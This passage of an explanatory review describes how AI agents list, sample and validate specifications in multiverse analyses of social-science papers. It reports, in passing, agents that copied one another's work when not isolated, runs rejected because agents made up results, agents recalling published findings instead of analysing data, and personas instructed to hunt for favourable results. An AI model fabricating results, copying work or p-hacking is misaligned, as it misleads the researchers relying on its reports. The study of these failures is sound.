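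The choice of significance test can matter more than any choice in the grid. Gao and Xiao report that in one of the ten papers, the published specification had p < .001 with the original standard errors, p = .15 with standard errors that accounted for the level at which treatment was assigned, and p = .305 with randomization inference. An agent that could choose the test after seeing the results could make the same finding look highly significant or not significant.

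Fixing the test in advance stops an agent from choosing it because of its result, but doesn't make it the right test. Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat the whole procedure on the ten papers. The model reached a different overall verdict on four, and three of those disagreements came from the designated inference.

### Running the grid and checking the code

Once the grid and the test are fixed, the implementer writes a script that estimates every specification. If an option cannot be run, the script must record an error rather than substitute another option, because the substitute's result would be mislabeled.

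In 259 of the 324 finance papers, the validator excluded at least one of the authors' own options. Another agent then ran a companion grid with those options restored. Readers who distrust the validator can compare the two grids to check whether its ratings changed the results.

The code reviewer compares the script with the validator's file and recomputes three specifications drawn at random. In the ten-paper study, the reviewers recorded five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 less serious but still major ones. The agents fixed or rebutted all of them before reporting any results. One implementer had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test. Another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, but had let the true effect leak into it. Both scripts would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agents caught both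 errors before the human researchers did.

The finance study had similar problems on a larger scale. The first review found critical errors, which made the estimates unreliable, in 49 papers (about 15%), and the agents fixed all of them. It also found less severe but still serious problems in 186 papers. Some of these remained because, from the second round on, a serious problem triggered another repair only if the reviewer had also found a critical one. In the end, 108 serious problems were unresolved across 69 papers, and 14 of those problems could change estimates.

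Those are the errors the reviewers noticed. Recomputing three specifications is a weak check by itself. If an error affects a tenth of the grid, three randomly chosen specifications will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), so most of the protection has to come from reading the code.

Code review also happens after the script has run, so corrections are no longer blind to the results. One of the ten papers studied a policy that started on a single date. The designated test compared the estimates at that date with estimates at other dates when nothing had happened, but many of the comparison windows included the true date. The reviewer objected, and the replacement windows were further away. This change made the results as a whole significant on both measures, with p falling from .09 to .035 on one and from .12 to .006 on the other. The correction had a good reason, but a sceptic would want to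 know that it came after the results, and Gao and Xiao do report it.

After the review, another agent picks the choices that most threaten the paper's claim and looks up what the authors wrote about them. The reporter then writes the report with a script that computes every number from the grid files. In the finance study, a final check reruns that script and accepts the report only if the new copy is identical.

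### What the agents may not read

No agent in the finance study may read a published critique, replication or reanalysis of the paper it is working on, because a critique often reveals under which options the result fails. Gao and Xiao identified between 6 and 49 forbidden sources per paper. Agents also may not open the folders of other papers. This precaution follows trial runs for an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which agents that were not isolated found and copied one another's work.

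The rules appear in every agent's instructions, so they depend partly on the agents obeying them. They also can't remove what a model already knows. The models' training data probably included most of the 324 papers and critiques of some of them, and Gao and Xiao had no way to tell whether an agent was analyzing a paper or remembering it. An agent that remembers a famous critique could add the option that damages the paper's result to the grid, or exclude it by holding that choice fixed, before seeing any estimates.

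### Why no grid is exhaustive

Descriptions of multiverse analysis often speak of running "all" defensible specifications. In the finance study, the median number of analysis choices per paper was 26 and the median number of options was 215. If a paper had exactly these numbers, with the same number of options at every choice, the full set of combinations would contain

(215/26)²⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²³

specifications, or nearly 10²⁴. The median grid had 192.

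The calculation is rough, because an even spread gives the largest possible total and many combinations would make no sense. But if only the 52% of options that the validators rated valid remained, an even spread would still give about 3 × 10¹⁶ specifications. A computer running a million of them per second would need more than 900 years to finish.

The median grid varies six choices, and the validator holds the other twenty or so fixed. For each fixed choice, it picks one option, writes down why, and uses that option in every specification. If it fixes the sample period, for example, all 192 specifications cover the same years. In 83% of cases it kept the paper's own option. In 40 of the 324 grids, it fixed a choice at an option it had rated invalid, usually because the paper had used that option.

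A grid can't show that a result depends on a choice that never varies. The validator selects which choices to vary before any results exist, so it has to guess which ones matter most. Holding most of the others at the authors' option probably also makes the claim look more robust than it is, since specifications that changed more of the authors' choices supported it less often on average.

A fixed choice can also lower a paper's support share. In one of the ten papers in Gao and Xiao, the treated and comparison groups were already drifting apart before the treatment, by an amount close to the published effect. The lister proposed a control for this drift, and the validator applied it in every specification. The support share was 10% (p < .05). When the OpenAI model repeated the procedure, its list did not include that control, and the support share was 46%. Gao and Xiao attribute the disagreement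 to the missing control, though the two runs also computed standard errors differently.

Gao and Xiao recommend pooling lists from several models. This should catch some omissions, but a longer list produces more combinations, so the validator would have to leave out more of them.

### Costs

In the ten-paper study, the agents cost $28 to $96 per paper at list prices (median $56) and worked for 2.0 to 4.9 hours on each. By comparison, Gao and Xiao cite a project in which human replication teams spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness, even with the original data and code.

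The dollar figures apply to papers that come with data and code. The finance study gives no price per paper, but it was a bigger job. In samples of its runs, the median paper took about 88 agents, most of which only ran check scripts, and 22 hours from start to finish. It used 126 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, including text that the agents reread from a cache.

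People also had to keep the pipeline going. The researchers restarted a stage in 91 of the 324 runs, mostly after a usage limit, a crash or the end of a session. They discarded two grids because the agents had replied to a message from the researchers instead of doing the work, and two more because a script check had passed them even though they were incomplete.

Lack of access to data, rather than lack of money, is often what prevents an agent from running an analysis. Of the 337 entries that Gao and Xiao took from an existing database of such papers, 136 did not make it through the pipeline, and 64 of these needed restricted, proprietary or hand-collected data.

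### When the choices are prompts

Some social scientists now survey language models instead of people, asking a model to answer as, say, a 50-year-old Republican from Ohio. They must make choices before there are any data to analyze, including which model to use, how to describe the person and how to word the question.

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (2026), Crainic, Yee and Koh drew a specification curve for these choices. They also varied the tone of the instructions, the number of example answers in the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Their grid had 2,592 cells. They used 600 specifications with six models and three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters.

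The models reproduced the direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans in 95% of specifications for two of the questions and 83% for the third. On gun control, the wording of the question explained 16% of the variation in the answers and the choice of model explained 6.5%, while on the other two questions the choice of model explained the most. But the gaps were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real voters on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed. Detecting this exaggeration required a comparison with human answers, because most specifications agreed on the direction and the specification curve alone would not have shown it.

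Other effects are less stable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a specification curve for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and questions, the effect ranged from a reversal to anchoring stronger than people usually show. A researcher could have picked a defensible combination to support almost any conclusion about whether language models show this bias.

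These studies differ from an ordinary multiverse, which analyzes the same data in different ways, because each specification produces new data. Two wordings of a question about gun control may also measure different things, in which case the specifications don't share an estimand. The finance papers had a median of 215 options, but a question can be worded in infinitely many ways. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that researchers who test several prompts and keep the best have compared only a small, arbitrary set that reflects their own intuitions. A grid of prompts has the same weakness, even if the researcher reports every result.

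## Specifications sampled from many AI analysts

A grid contains only options that someone thought to list, and it varies only a few of the choices. Alternatively, researchers give the same data and question to many *AI analysts*, language-model agents that each carry out a full data analysis alone, and use the analyses they return as the set of specifications. The red-card and immigration studies used the same design with human teams.

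Each AI analyst makes every decision, from exclusions to standard errors, so all the choices can vary at once. But unlike the lister and the validator, AI analysts see results while they work, so the results can influence which analyses they choose.

### Three hypotheses and five personas

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports on 4,946 analyses of three hypotheses. The first came from the red-card question that Silberzahn and colleagues had given to 29 human teams. The second was that AI assistance makes programmers slower, tested with data from a 2025 randomized trial. The third was that Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each hypothesis, and the analysts decided everything else. Each analyst then judged whether the data supported the hypothesis.

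Four models from 2025 ran the analyses, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each worked under five personas, or instructions about what attitude to take. One persona was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was convinced that it was true. The other two told the agent to search for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis. The stronger of the two added, in capital letters, that the agent must succeed and that the user did not care how.

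A separate AI auditor read the transcript of every run and rejected about a third of the runs, for example because the agent had made up results or estimated the wrong quantity. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the first three personas and more than half under the two that required a search.

The auditor's screening narrowed the gap between personas, but the remaining analysts still disagreed. Their estimates for television news ranged from negative to positive. The share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest search persona than under the sceptical one for television news, and 66 points higher for the programming trial. This share counts the analysts' verdicts, whereas the support share counts signs and p-values.

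Most of the shift came from telling agents to search, since the sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly. Runs with a search instruction therefore shouldn't be pooled with neutral ones. They show how far someone could push the result, but provide little evidence of what an ordinary analyst would find.

Bertran and colleagues also used sampling to test how much a written method leaves open. They gave the AI analysts one human team's documented specification from the red-card study and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's own, and the decisions the team had not documented didn't change the conclusion. A wide spread would have shown that the description was too vague to determine the answer. However, the test covered only one specification, and the red-card results are well known. In early trials, some agents had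 recalled published findings instead of analyzing the data, so recall may partly explain the agreement.

### Exploring analyses and selecting one

Human many-analyst studies usually record only what each team reported. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) logged everything their agents tried before reporting a result. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and ran 20 agents under each. They told every agent to analyze the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result.

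Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then picked one of the 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues kept the 137 of 160 main findings that passed a separate AI review.

Agents with the pro-immigration persona reported more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare than agents with the anti-immigration persona. The average gap was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. This was 72% of the 0.028 gap among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

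In the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between them widened over the following rounds, and widened again when they picked their main findings. Miao and colleagues call the growth from the first round to the tenth *exploration*, and the further jump from the tenth-round average to the main findings *selection*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the two groups start level, average +0.004 and −0.004 in the tenth round, and report +0.010 and −0.010 as their main findings. The final gap is 0.020, of which 0.008 comes from exploration and 0.012 from selection. In the real data, both parts were substantial for all four questions.

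Exploration affected the estimates through ordinary analytic decisions. The dataset included two measures of immigration, the stock (the share of residents born abroad) and the flow (recent net migration). Specifications that used flows tended to give positive estimates, while those that used stocks tended to give negative ones. The odds that a specification used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. In one pair of runs, both agents found a weak negative association in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had produced it and decided to control for them. This suspicion was reasonable, although across all specifications this control made a positive estimate slightly less likely.

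Exploration can itself involve selection. An agent that sees an unwelcome result in round three and tries something else in round four is already choosing analyses based on results, but Miao and colleagues' method counts this as exploration. So logging all 100 models doesn't by itself give a neutral sample of the possible analyses. To offset this, Miao and colleagues pooled the runs of both personas with 20 runs that had no stated belief. Of about 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those had a negative estimate. They used this pool to compute an m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is.

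The choice between stocks and flows mattered more than any other in that pool. Engzell's objection to the human study applies here too. Stocks and flows are different quantities, so part of the spread comes from mixing estimands. That mixing doesn't explain all of the disagreement between personas, since a gap remained when Miao and colleagues prescribed both the immigration measure and the outcome.

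Other evidence suggests that a belief alone has little effect. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 20 runs each. Adding an anti-immigration belief changed which methods the agents used, but not their average estimates or their verdicts. The difference from Miao and colleagues' results may come from the procedure. Miao and colleagues reminded each agent of its perspective in every round and made it settle on one model out of 100, so a belief had many chances to influence the result.

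### The pilot with 150 agents

Gao and Xiao tried sampling before they built their listing pipeline. They gave 150 Claude agents the trading records of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index and asked how six features of the market, such as trading volume, had changed between 2015 and 2024. Following the design of the #fincap project, the agents first worked independently, then revised their work after peer review and again after reading the best reports.

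Very few choices produced a lot of disagreement in the first stage. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the 150 agents gave essentially two answers. Both can be true because dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, and the fund's price rose over the period.

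Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. Some agents judged market efficiency by *autocorrelation*, or how strongly one price change predicts the next. Those that took its absolute value found a typical change of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

In the second stage, two AI reviewers criticized each report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, the spread of estimates stayed about the same for all six hypotheses. Overall, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it. If one analysis had been clearly best, good reviews should have moved the agents towards it.

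Then the agents read the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top reports. On volume, 87% of the agents measuring in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those measuring in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation, because agents who had learned which measure was better would have moved in one direction. Agreement among agents that have read each other's reports is therefore weak evidence, so anyone who samples AI analysts has to keep them from seeing each other's work.

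The choice of specification also depends on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, while every agent running the larger Claude Opus used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex estimates for volume spanned only 1.7 points. A researcher who sampled only Codex would have concluded that the volume result hardly depends on analysis choices.

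### What sampling misses

All 150 agents in the pilot estimated change over time by fitting a straight trend line with ordinary regression. In the #fincap project, 58% of the human teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. If each agent had independently had even a 2% chance of using that method, there would have been only about a 5% chance that none of the 150 used it (0.98¹⁵⁰).

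Fitting a trend line and averaging the yearly relative changes can give very different answers. Suppose a quantity is 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 100 in the third. The trend line is flat, but the relative changes are −50% and +100%, which average to growth of 25% a year.

Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions may be partly responsible, since asking for an average change per year sounds like asking for a trend line. The instructions are probably not the whole explanation. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions and background material the #fincap teams had received, and compared 158 runs with the 164 human teams. The AI analysts again mostly fitted a linear trend, while the human teams were more evenly divided among several approaches.

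The AI analysts also almost never worked with daily data, which many human teams used, and they rarely removed outliers or the minutes around the market's opening and closing. The model may have had less reason to do this cleaning because it couldn't look at the data, which were confidential. It saw only a description of them and wrote code for others to run.

For most of the six hypotheses, the AI estimates were less spread out than the human ones. On the more complex hypotheses they also centred on different values, so the narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean greater precision. Weak work by some human teams doesn't seem to explain this difference, because the eight strongest teams had much the same medians as the rest.

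Whether a missing approach is a loss depends on the purpose of the multiverse. Huang and colleagues don't claim that the humans were right, and an average growth rate of 25% is hard to defend for a quantity that ended where it began. A multiverse meant to include only defensible specifications might be better without that approach. But one meant to show what researchers in a field could have reported is badly incomplete if it lacks the approach most of them used.

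Alizadeh and colleagues found a wider range of methods. On the immigration question, Codex used about as varied a set of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many specifications per run as Codex. The range may have been wider than in the finance tasks because each agent could report dozens of models, rather than one estimate per hypothesis. Still, running more specifications doesn't guarantee wider coverage. Only 3.8% of Claude Code's estimates were positive and significant, compared with 19.4% in a random sample of 20 human teams, and Codex never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

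Miao and colleagues report that about 80% of the human specifications on immigration used a type of statistical model that their agents also used. This measure is coarse because two regressions of the same type can differ in everything else. The researchers also named several model types in their prompt and told the agents to vary seven kinds of choice, so part of the variety in the agents' specifications came from the prompt.

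### Recovering the choices from code

Comparing many AI analysts means finding where hundreds of scripts differ. The usual method is to sort each decision into categories fixed in advance. Bertran and colleagues did this, but a third of the 1,120 items extracted from 207 of their red-card analyses fitted none of the categories. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) describe a system that builds the categories from the code. They applied it to 204 of those AI analyses and 19 scripts by human teams from the original study.

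The system uses language models for three main steps:

1. It divides each script so that every line either belongs to a decision or does routine work such as loading a file. It then links each decision to the sentences in the report that describe it.
2. It merges decisions that do the same thing in different words. Two decisions count as one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. In doubtful cases the system keeps them apart, because a wrong merger would hide a disagreement.
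3. It groups the options into analysis choices by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Treating skin tone as a continuous scale and splitting it into two groups are alternatives, so they belong to the same choice. Adjusting for a player's position is compatible with either, so it belongs to another.

The system automatically separates two options it has grouped as alternatives if they occur together in at least two analyses. A person decides any merges the system can't settle from the evidence.

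The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which the system reduced to 777 options at 317 analysis choices. Most of these choices came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a choice *pivotal* if at least a quarter of the analyses faced it and it scores above 1.5 on a measure of how divided they were. To calculate the score, they square the share of analyses taking each option, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Analyses that never faced the choice count as a separate option. An even split between two options scores 2, and a split of 90% to 10% scores about 1.2. Only 17 of the 317 choices were pivotal.

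The choice of how to compute standard errors was more strongly associated than any other tested choice with whether an AI analyst declared the hypothesis supported. This fits Gao and Xiao's experience with the designated inference, but the association may not be causal, because analysts who choose one option often choose certain others with it.

Between 7 and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. That figure is uncertain because using a different model to link code and text roughly doubled it in one comparison. Vague descriptions may hide more decisions. Working from the reports alone, the system recovered about 64% of the coded decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones, so a critic who has only the paper would miss many of the choices.

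The total of 317 is also uncertain, because the grouping step gave between 281 and 317 choices when Balaji and colleagues repeated it on identical input. The common choices were stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had faced in one build of the map reappeared in a second. ForkSCOPE solves the problem of fixed categories, but narrow samples remain a problem because it can't recover an option that no analyst used.

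### Listing compared with sampling

Listing and sampling miss different choices. A grid holds most of the listed choices fixed, while a sample can vary any choice, including ones that nobody would think to list. Of the choices that came up most often in the red-card analyses, 60% had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list of main decisions. However, a sample contains only the choices that agents make by default. An agent that always fits a trend line might still be able to suggest average relative changes if someone asked for alternatives.

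Sampling is also repetitive. An option that 1% of agents would take has a 22% chance of never appearing in 150 runs, while the popular options appear again and again. Gao and Xiao chose listing mainly for this reason. The repetition does show which analyses are common, whereas a grid gives every combination the same weight. But it shows only what is common among runs of a particular model, which can be misleading, as in the Codex result for trading volume.

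The costs depend on what each method has to deliver:

| Work | What it produced | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, by Gao and Xiao | A grid of 100 to 250 specifications for one paper, with reproduction and code review | $28 to $96 |
| Sampling, by Miao and colleagues | About 6,000 specifications for one question | About $100 |
| Sampling, in Gao and Xiao's pilot | 150 analyses of six hypotheses, each revised twice | $1,558 |
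| ForkSCOPE | A map of the choices in 223 existing analyses | $804 |

Miao and colleagues paid less than 2 cents per specification, compared with about 32 cents in the ten-paper listing study. Their cost was low partly because the agents recorded each specification in a prescribed format. If agents work freely, recovering their choices with ForkSCOPE adds about $3.60 per analysis, more than twice what Miao and colleagues paid for a run of 100 specifications.

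The two methods can also be combined. Researchers could sample analysts from several models, chart their choices with ForkSCOPE, and give the options to a validator that builds a grid. Balaji and colleagues designed their output to fit tools such as Boba, which generate the combinations. The sampled analysts will have seen results, but the validator doesn't have to if it receives the options without the estimates they led to.

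## How reliably AI validators judge defensibility

Some specifications will be indefensible whether agents list or sample them, and a validator has to remove those. In Gao and Xiao's pipeline, the validator rates each option before any agent estimates an alternative specification. Bertran et al. and Miao et al. instead had an AI reviewer rate each finished analysis.

If the validator rates options in advance, the results can't influence its ratings, and a single rating covers every specification that would use the option. But the validator has to foresee which options will conflict, and it can't catch coding mistakes because the code doesn't exist yet. A validator that reviews finished analyses can see how the options work together, but if it also sees the estimate, it may judge analyses with surprising results more harshly.

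### Valid, questionable and invalid options

Under Gao and Xiao's rubric, an option is valid if it meets all three of Simonsohn and colleagues' conditions, questionable if its fit with the claim is only arguable, and invalid if it breaks a condition outright. In the tutoring lottery, adjusting for last year's score would be valid, controlling for hours of practice would be invalid, and replacing the maths test with teachers' grades would probably be questionable, because grades may also reflect behaviour.

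The rubric lists the usual grounds for an invalid rating, such as computing standard errors as if pupils were independent when the lottery drew whole schools, or ignoring a known randomization when computing p-values.

When states adopt a law at different times, the standard regression includes comparisons that use early adopters as controls for late ones, which can hide the law's effect. Suppose one state adopted a law in 2000 and another in 2010, and the law raises some outcome by one more point each year it is in force. From 2009 to 2012, the outcome rises by three points in both states, so an analyst who uses the early state as the control for the late one will conclude that the law did nothing. A validator therefore has grounds to rate the regression invalid even if the original study used it.

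In the ten-paper study, the validators rated 51% of 1,857 options valid, 34% questionable and 15% invalid. The shares in Gao and Xiao's finance study were close to these, at 52%, 27% and 21%.

The distinction between valid and questionable options made little difference to the results. In the finance study, 38% of specifications used at least one questionable option, but excluding them changed the mean support share from 24% to 23% (p < .10). The distinction between questionable and invalid options probably matters more, because it determines whether an option can be included in the grid.

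### Reviews of finished analyses

Bertran and colleagues' auditor saw each run's code and output as well as its report. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 criteria, such as how the agent had measured uncertainty. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the auditor and one of the four models that ran the analyses. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26% to 48% of the runs from each of the other three. It may have favoured work that resembled its own, or its analyses may have been the best. Under the strongest search persona, however, it rejected 48% of its own runs, compared with 32% for the smaller Claude Haiku.

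Miao and colleagues avoided this problem by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 review analyses that Claude had produced. The reviewer read a summary of each analysis, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and method for standard errors. It was told to pass any analysis that a competent researcher could defend, and to fail those with an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Using a different measure or model from the one the reviewer would have chosen did not count as an error.

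In Miao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 passed 86% of the 160 main findings. This figure isn't comparable with the 67% in Bertran and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4 judged a summary, so it could not have spotted a coding error, and another agent had already repaired faulty standard errors before the review. Miao and colleagues also hadn't told any agent to search for a particular result. They ran the review three times and the pass rate barely changed, although different analyses may have passed each time.

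To check the AI reviewer, Miao and colleagues had people with PhD-level training in statistics rate 40 of the analyses, with three raters per analysis. The raters used the same instructions as the AI reviewer and didn't know that an AI had done the analyses. At least two of the three raters passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), but the raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which means that two raters gave the same verdict about 60% of the time.

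The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, for a score of 0.52. A reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31, so a more useful measure is whether the AI and the experts rejected the same analyses. The published figures imply that the AI rejected 11 and the human majority rejected nine, with four in common. Two or three would be expected to overlap by chance. This is weak evidence that the AI can identify the analyses experts distrust, but the test is a poor one because the sample is small and the experts disagreed so much with each other.

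This weakness affects other conclusions in the study. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in pass rates between agents with opposing beliefs and concluded that neither side had done worse work, but a reviewer that can't tell good work from bad would also pass both sides equally often. The pool used to compute m-values depends on the same kind of review.

### A second company's model

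Gao and Xiao tested their validator by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole procedure on the ten papers. They matched 334 options by hand between the two runs, and the two models gave the same grade to 221 of them, or 66%. If both had assigned grades at random in the proportions of the ten-paper study, they would have agreed on about 40%. Only 17 of the 113 disagreements were between valid and invalid, and the rest involved the middle grade.

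The models agreed more often about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and whom to include (60%), probably because textbooks give more guidance on estimators than on whether a particular variable captures a particular claim. Agreement also varied by paper, from 45% to 88%.

The 66% excludes options that only one model listed. Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary variation between runs. Nobody knows how large that variation is, because even the finance study ran each paper through the pipeline only once, with one validator.

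The support shares (p < .05) often differed a lot, even where Gao and Xiao judged that the two runs had reached the same overall verdict on the published conclusion:

| Paper | Support share, Claude | Support share, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | No |
| B | 9% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| D, first outcome | 78% | 0% | No |
| E | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| F, secondary analysis | 20% | Not comparable | Yes |
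| G | 17% | 6% | Yes |
| H | 0% | 38% | No |
| I | 10% | 46% | No |
| J | 47% | 0% | Yes |

Paper F has no comparable figure because the OpenAI run scored its specifications against the wrong sign. Gao and Xiao count Paper J as agreement despite the gap between 47% and 0%. In the Claude run, 90 of the 91 supporting specifications also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so neither run gave good reason to believe the result. This reading is sensible, but it makes the count of six matching verdicts out of ten depend partly on their judgement.

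### Paper H and the choice of test

Paper H studies a randomly assigned treatment and claims that it affects one subgroup more than another. Claude chose randomization inference, and none of its 180 specifications was significant (the smallest p-value was .12). GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wild cluster bootstrap, the method used in the paper, and 38% of its 120 specifications supported the claim.

The subgroups already differed before the treatment, and the authors' model removes only part of that difference. To measure the remainder, the agents redrew the random assignment many times with no treatment effect built in. The estimates should have averaged zero, but under the authors' specification they averaged about four-fifths of the published estimate.

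If the published estimate were 10, randomization inference would compare it with fake estimates centred on 8, so 10 would not be unusual. The actual p-value was .229. The bootstrap tests whether the estimate differs from zero, and the difference was significant at the .05 level for the authors' specification. When the agents changed the model so that the fake estimates averaged zero, the real estimate fell by about 40% and was far from significant.

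Gao and Xiao say only that the two methods address different questions. But for the authors' own specification, the redrawn assignments give good reason to side with Claude, because they show a bias that the bootstrap did not detect. It's less clear how far this applies to the OpenAI grid, which contained other specifications that may not all have had the same bias.

### Paper I and the missing control

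Paper I is the study mentioned earlier in which the treated and comparison groups were drifting apart before the treatment, and only Claude listed a control for this. Suppose the treated group's outcome was growing by one point a year more than the comparison group's, and the treatment then added one point. An analyst who compares the three-year averages before and after the treatment will find an effect of four points, because the averages are three years apart and the drift contributes three points. Controlling for the drift brings the estimate back to one point.

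The numbers in that example are invented, but the proportions are close to those in Paper I. Gao and Xiao's agents tried three ways of accounting for the drift and for a change in the comparison group. The resulting estimates were a quarter to a third of the published effect, with p-values from .075 to .25.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher support share than Claude (46% against 10%) but a lower sign share (50% against 64%), because nearly all of its estimates with the published sign were significant, while most of Claude's were not. The two runs also used different estimators, so the missing control may not explain the whole gap.

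No validator could have prevented this disagreement, because a validator rates only the options it receives. GPT-5.6 Sol's list omitted the control, so even a perfect validator would still have built a grid without it.

Claude's decision to use the control in every specification is also questionable. A control for drift can remove part of a real effect that builds up gradually, so some researchers would hesitate to require it. The decision also excluded the published specification from the grid. Two grids, one with the control and one without, would have shown readers how much the results depend on it.

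### When a validator overrules the authors

Validators often reject choices that authors made and journals accepted. For 259 finance papers, the main grid left out at least one of the authors' own options, and Gao and Xiao compared it with a companion grid that restored them. Validators had rated 507 of the 633 restored options invalid and had left out the other 126 by fixing the choice at a different option.

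Among the 251 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, restoring the options raised the mean support share from 23% to 26% (p < .10). The share rose for 115 papers, fell for 77 and stayed the same for 59. The mean was 28% among specifications that used the authors' option at every restored choice. Strict ratings therefore explain only a small part of the low support in the finance study. The authors' choices also didn't consistently favour their claims.

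However, the restored grids kept the validator's designated inference, so they did not bring back any of the authors' standard errors that the validator had replaced. Gao and Xiao give some idea of how much this matters in finance. They looked at 114 claims whose main estimate they had reproduced and whose p-value was at most .10 by the authors' own method. When they judged the authors' specification by the designated inference instead, 81% of the claims still held. Most of the others failed because of the change in method.

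Rating an analytic choice invalid can also change the estimated size of an effect. In Paper A of the ten-paper study, the validator rejected the paper's set of control variables because several had been measured after the treatment. Two of them also jumped at the date of the policy change, which suggests that the policy affected them. Without these controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one. The p-values for the two jumps were .046 and .048, so the authors could reasonably argue that this evidence is thin. The timing of the measurements is a better reason for the rating. Gao and Xiao recommend letting authors inspect and dispute such ratings before anyone publishes an assessment that names them.

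### Agreement and correctness

Gao and Xiao also had a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, repeat the validator's job on four of the ten papers. All three models agreed on Paper B, where the authors had computed standard errors at a finer level than the one at which treatment was assigned. The models disagreed on the other three. For Papers A and D, GPT-6 Astra approved none of the available methods for the main p-values.

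The three models' agreement on Paper B is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it appears, because they probably learned from much the same econometrics literature and the rubric specifically names this error as grounds for an invalid rating. Models that follow the same written rule will agree whether or not the rule is right. Statistical theory strongly supports this rule, regardless of whether the models agree.

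On Paper H, GPT-6 Astra chose the wild cluster bootstrap, as GPT-5.6 Sol had, and rated randomization inference questionable. A majority vote among the three models would therefore have gone against Claude. But the two models in the majority came from the same company, and the bias that appeared when agents redrew the assignment is better evidence than the vote count.

Human experts can't easily settle the matter either, because they also share textbooks and habits, and the raters in Miao and colleagues' study agreed with one another too rarely to serve as a firm standard.

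A better test would use cases with a known answer. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated study of inflammation and depression, for example, controlling for fatigue is wrong because of how they generated the data. Researchers could give validators many such datasets and count how often the validators accept bad options and reject good ones. Gao and Xiao call for a similar benchmark that includes findings known to be robust, null results and deliberately flawed analyses. They acknowledge that ten papers are too few to estimate how often their method raises false alarms.

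Disagreement between models is useful even without such a benchmark. If two validators grade an option differently or designate different tests, a researcher knows which decision to examine and can report the results under both judgments.

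## Summarizing the results and testing them as a whole

After a validator removes the indefensible options, an agent runs the rest and may produce anywhere from a dozen to several thousand estimates. A specification curve shows all of them. Most reports also condense them into a few numbers, such as the support share, and some test whether chance alone could have produced the whole set.

### Reading a specification curve

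The upper panel of the curve shows how widely the estimates range and where they cross zero. Many curves also show the significant estimates in colour. The upward slope means little, because sorting makes any set of numbers rise.

The lower part is usually more informative. The marks for an option that matters bunch at one end of the curve, while those for an option that makes no difference appear all along it. In the tomboy study from the textbook chapter *Specification curve analysis*, the marks for the right hand all lie at the end with the strongest negative estimates, while those for the logarithmic scale and the control variables show no such pattern.

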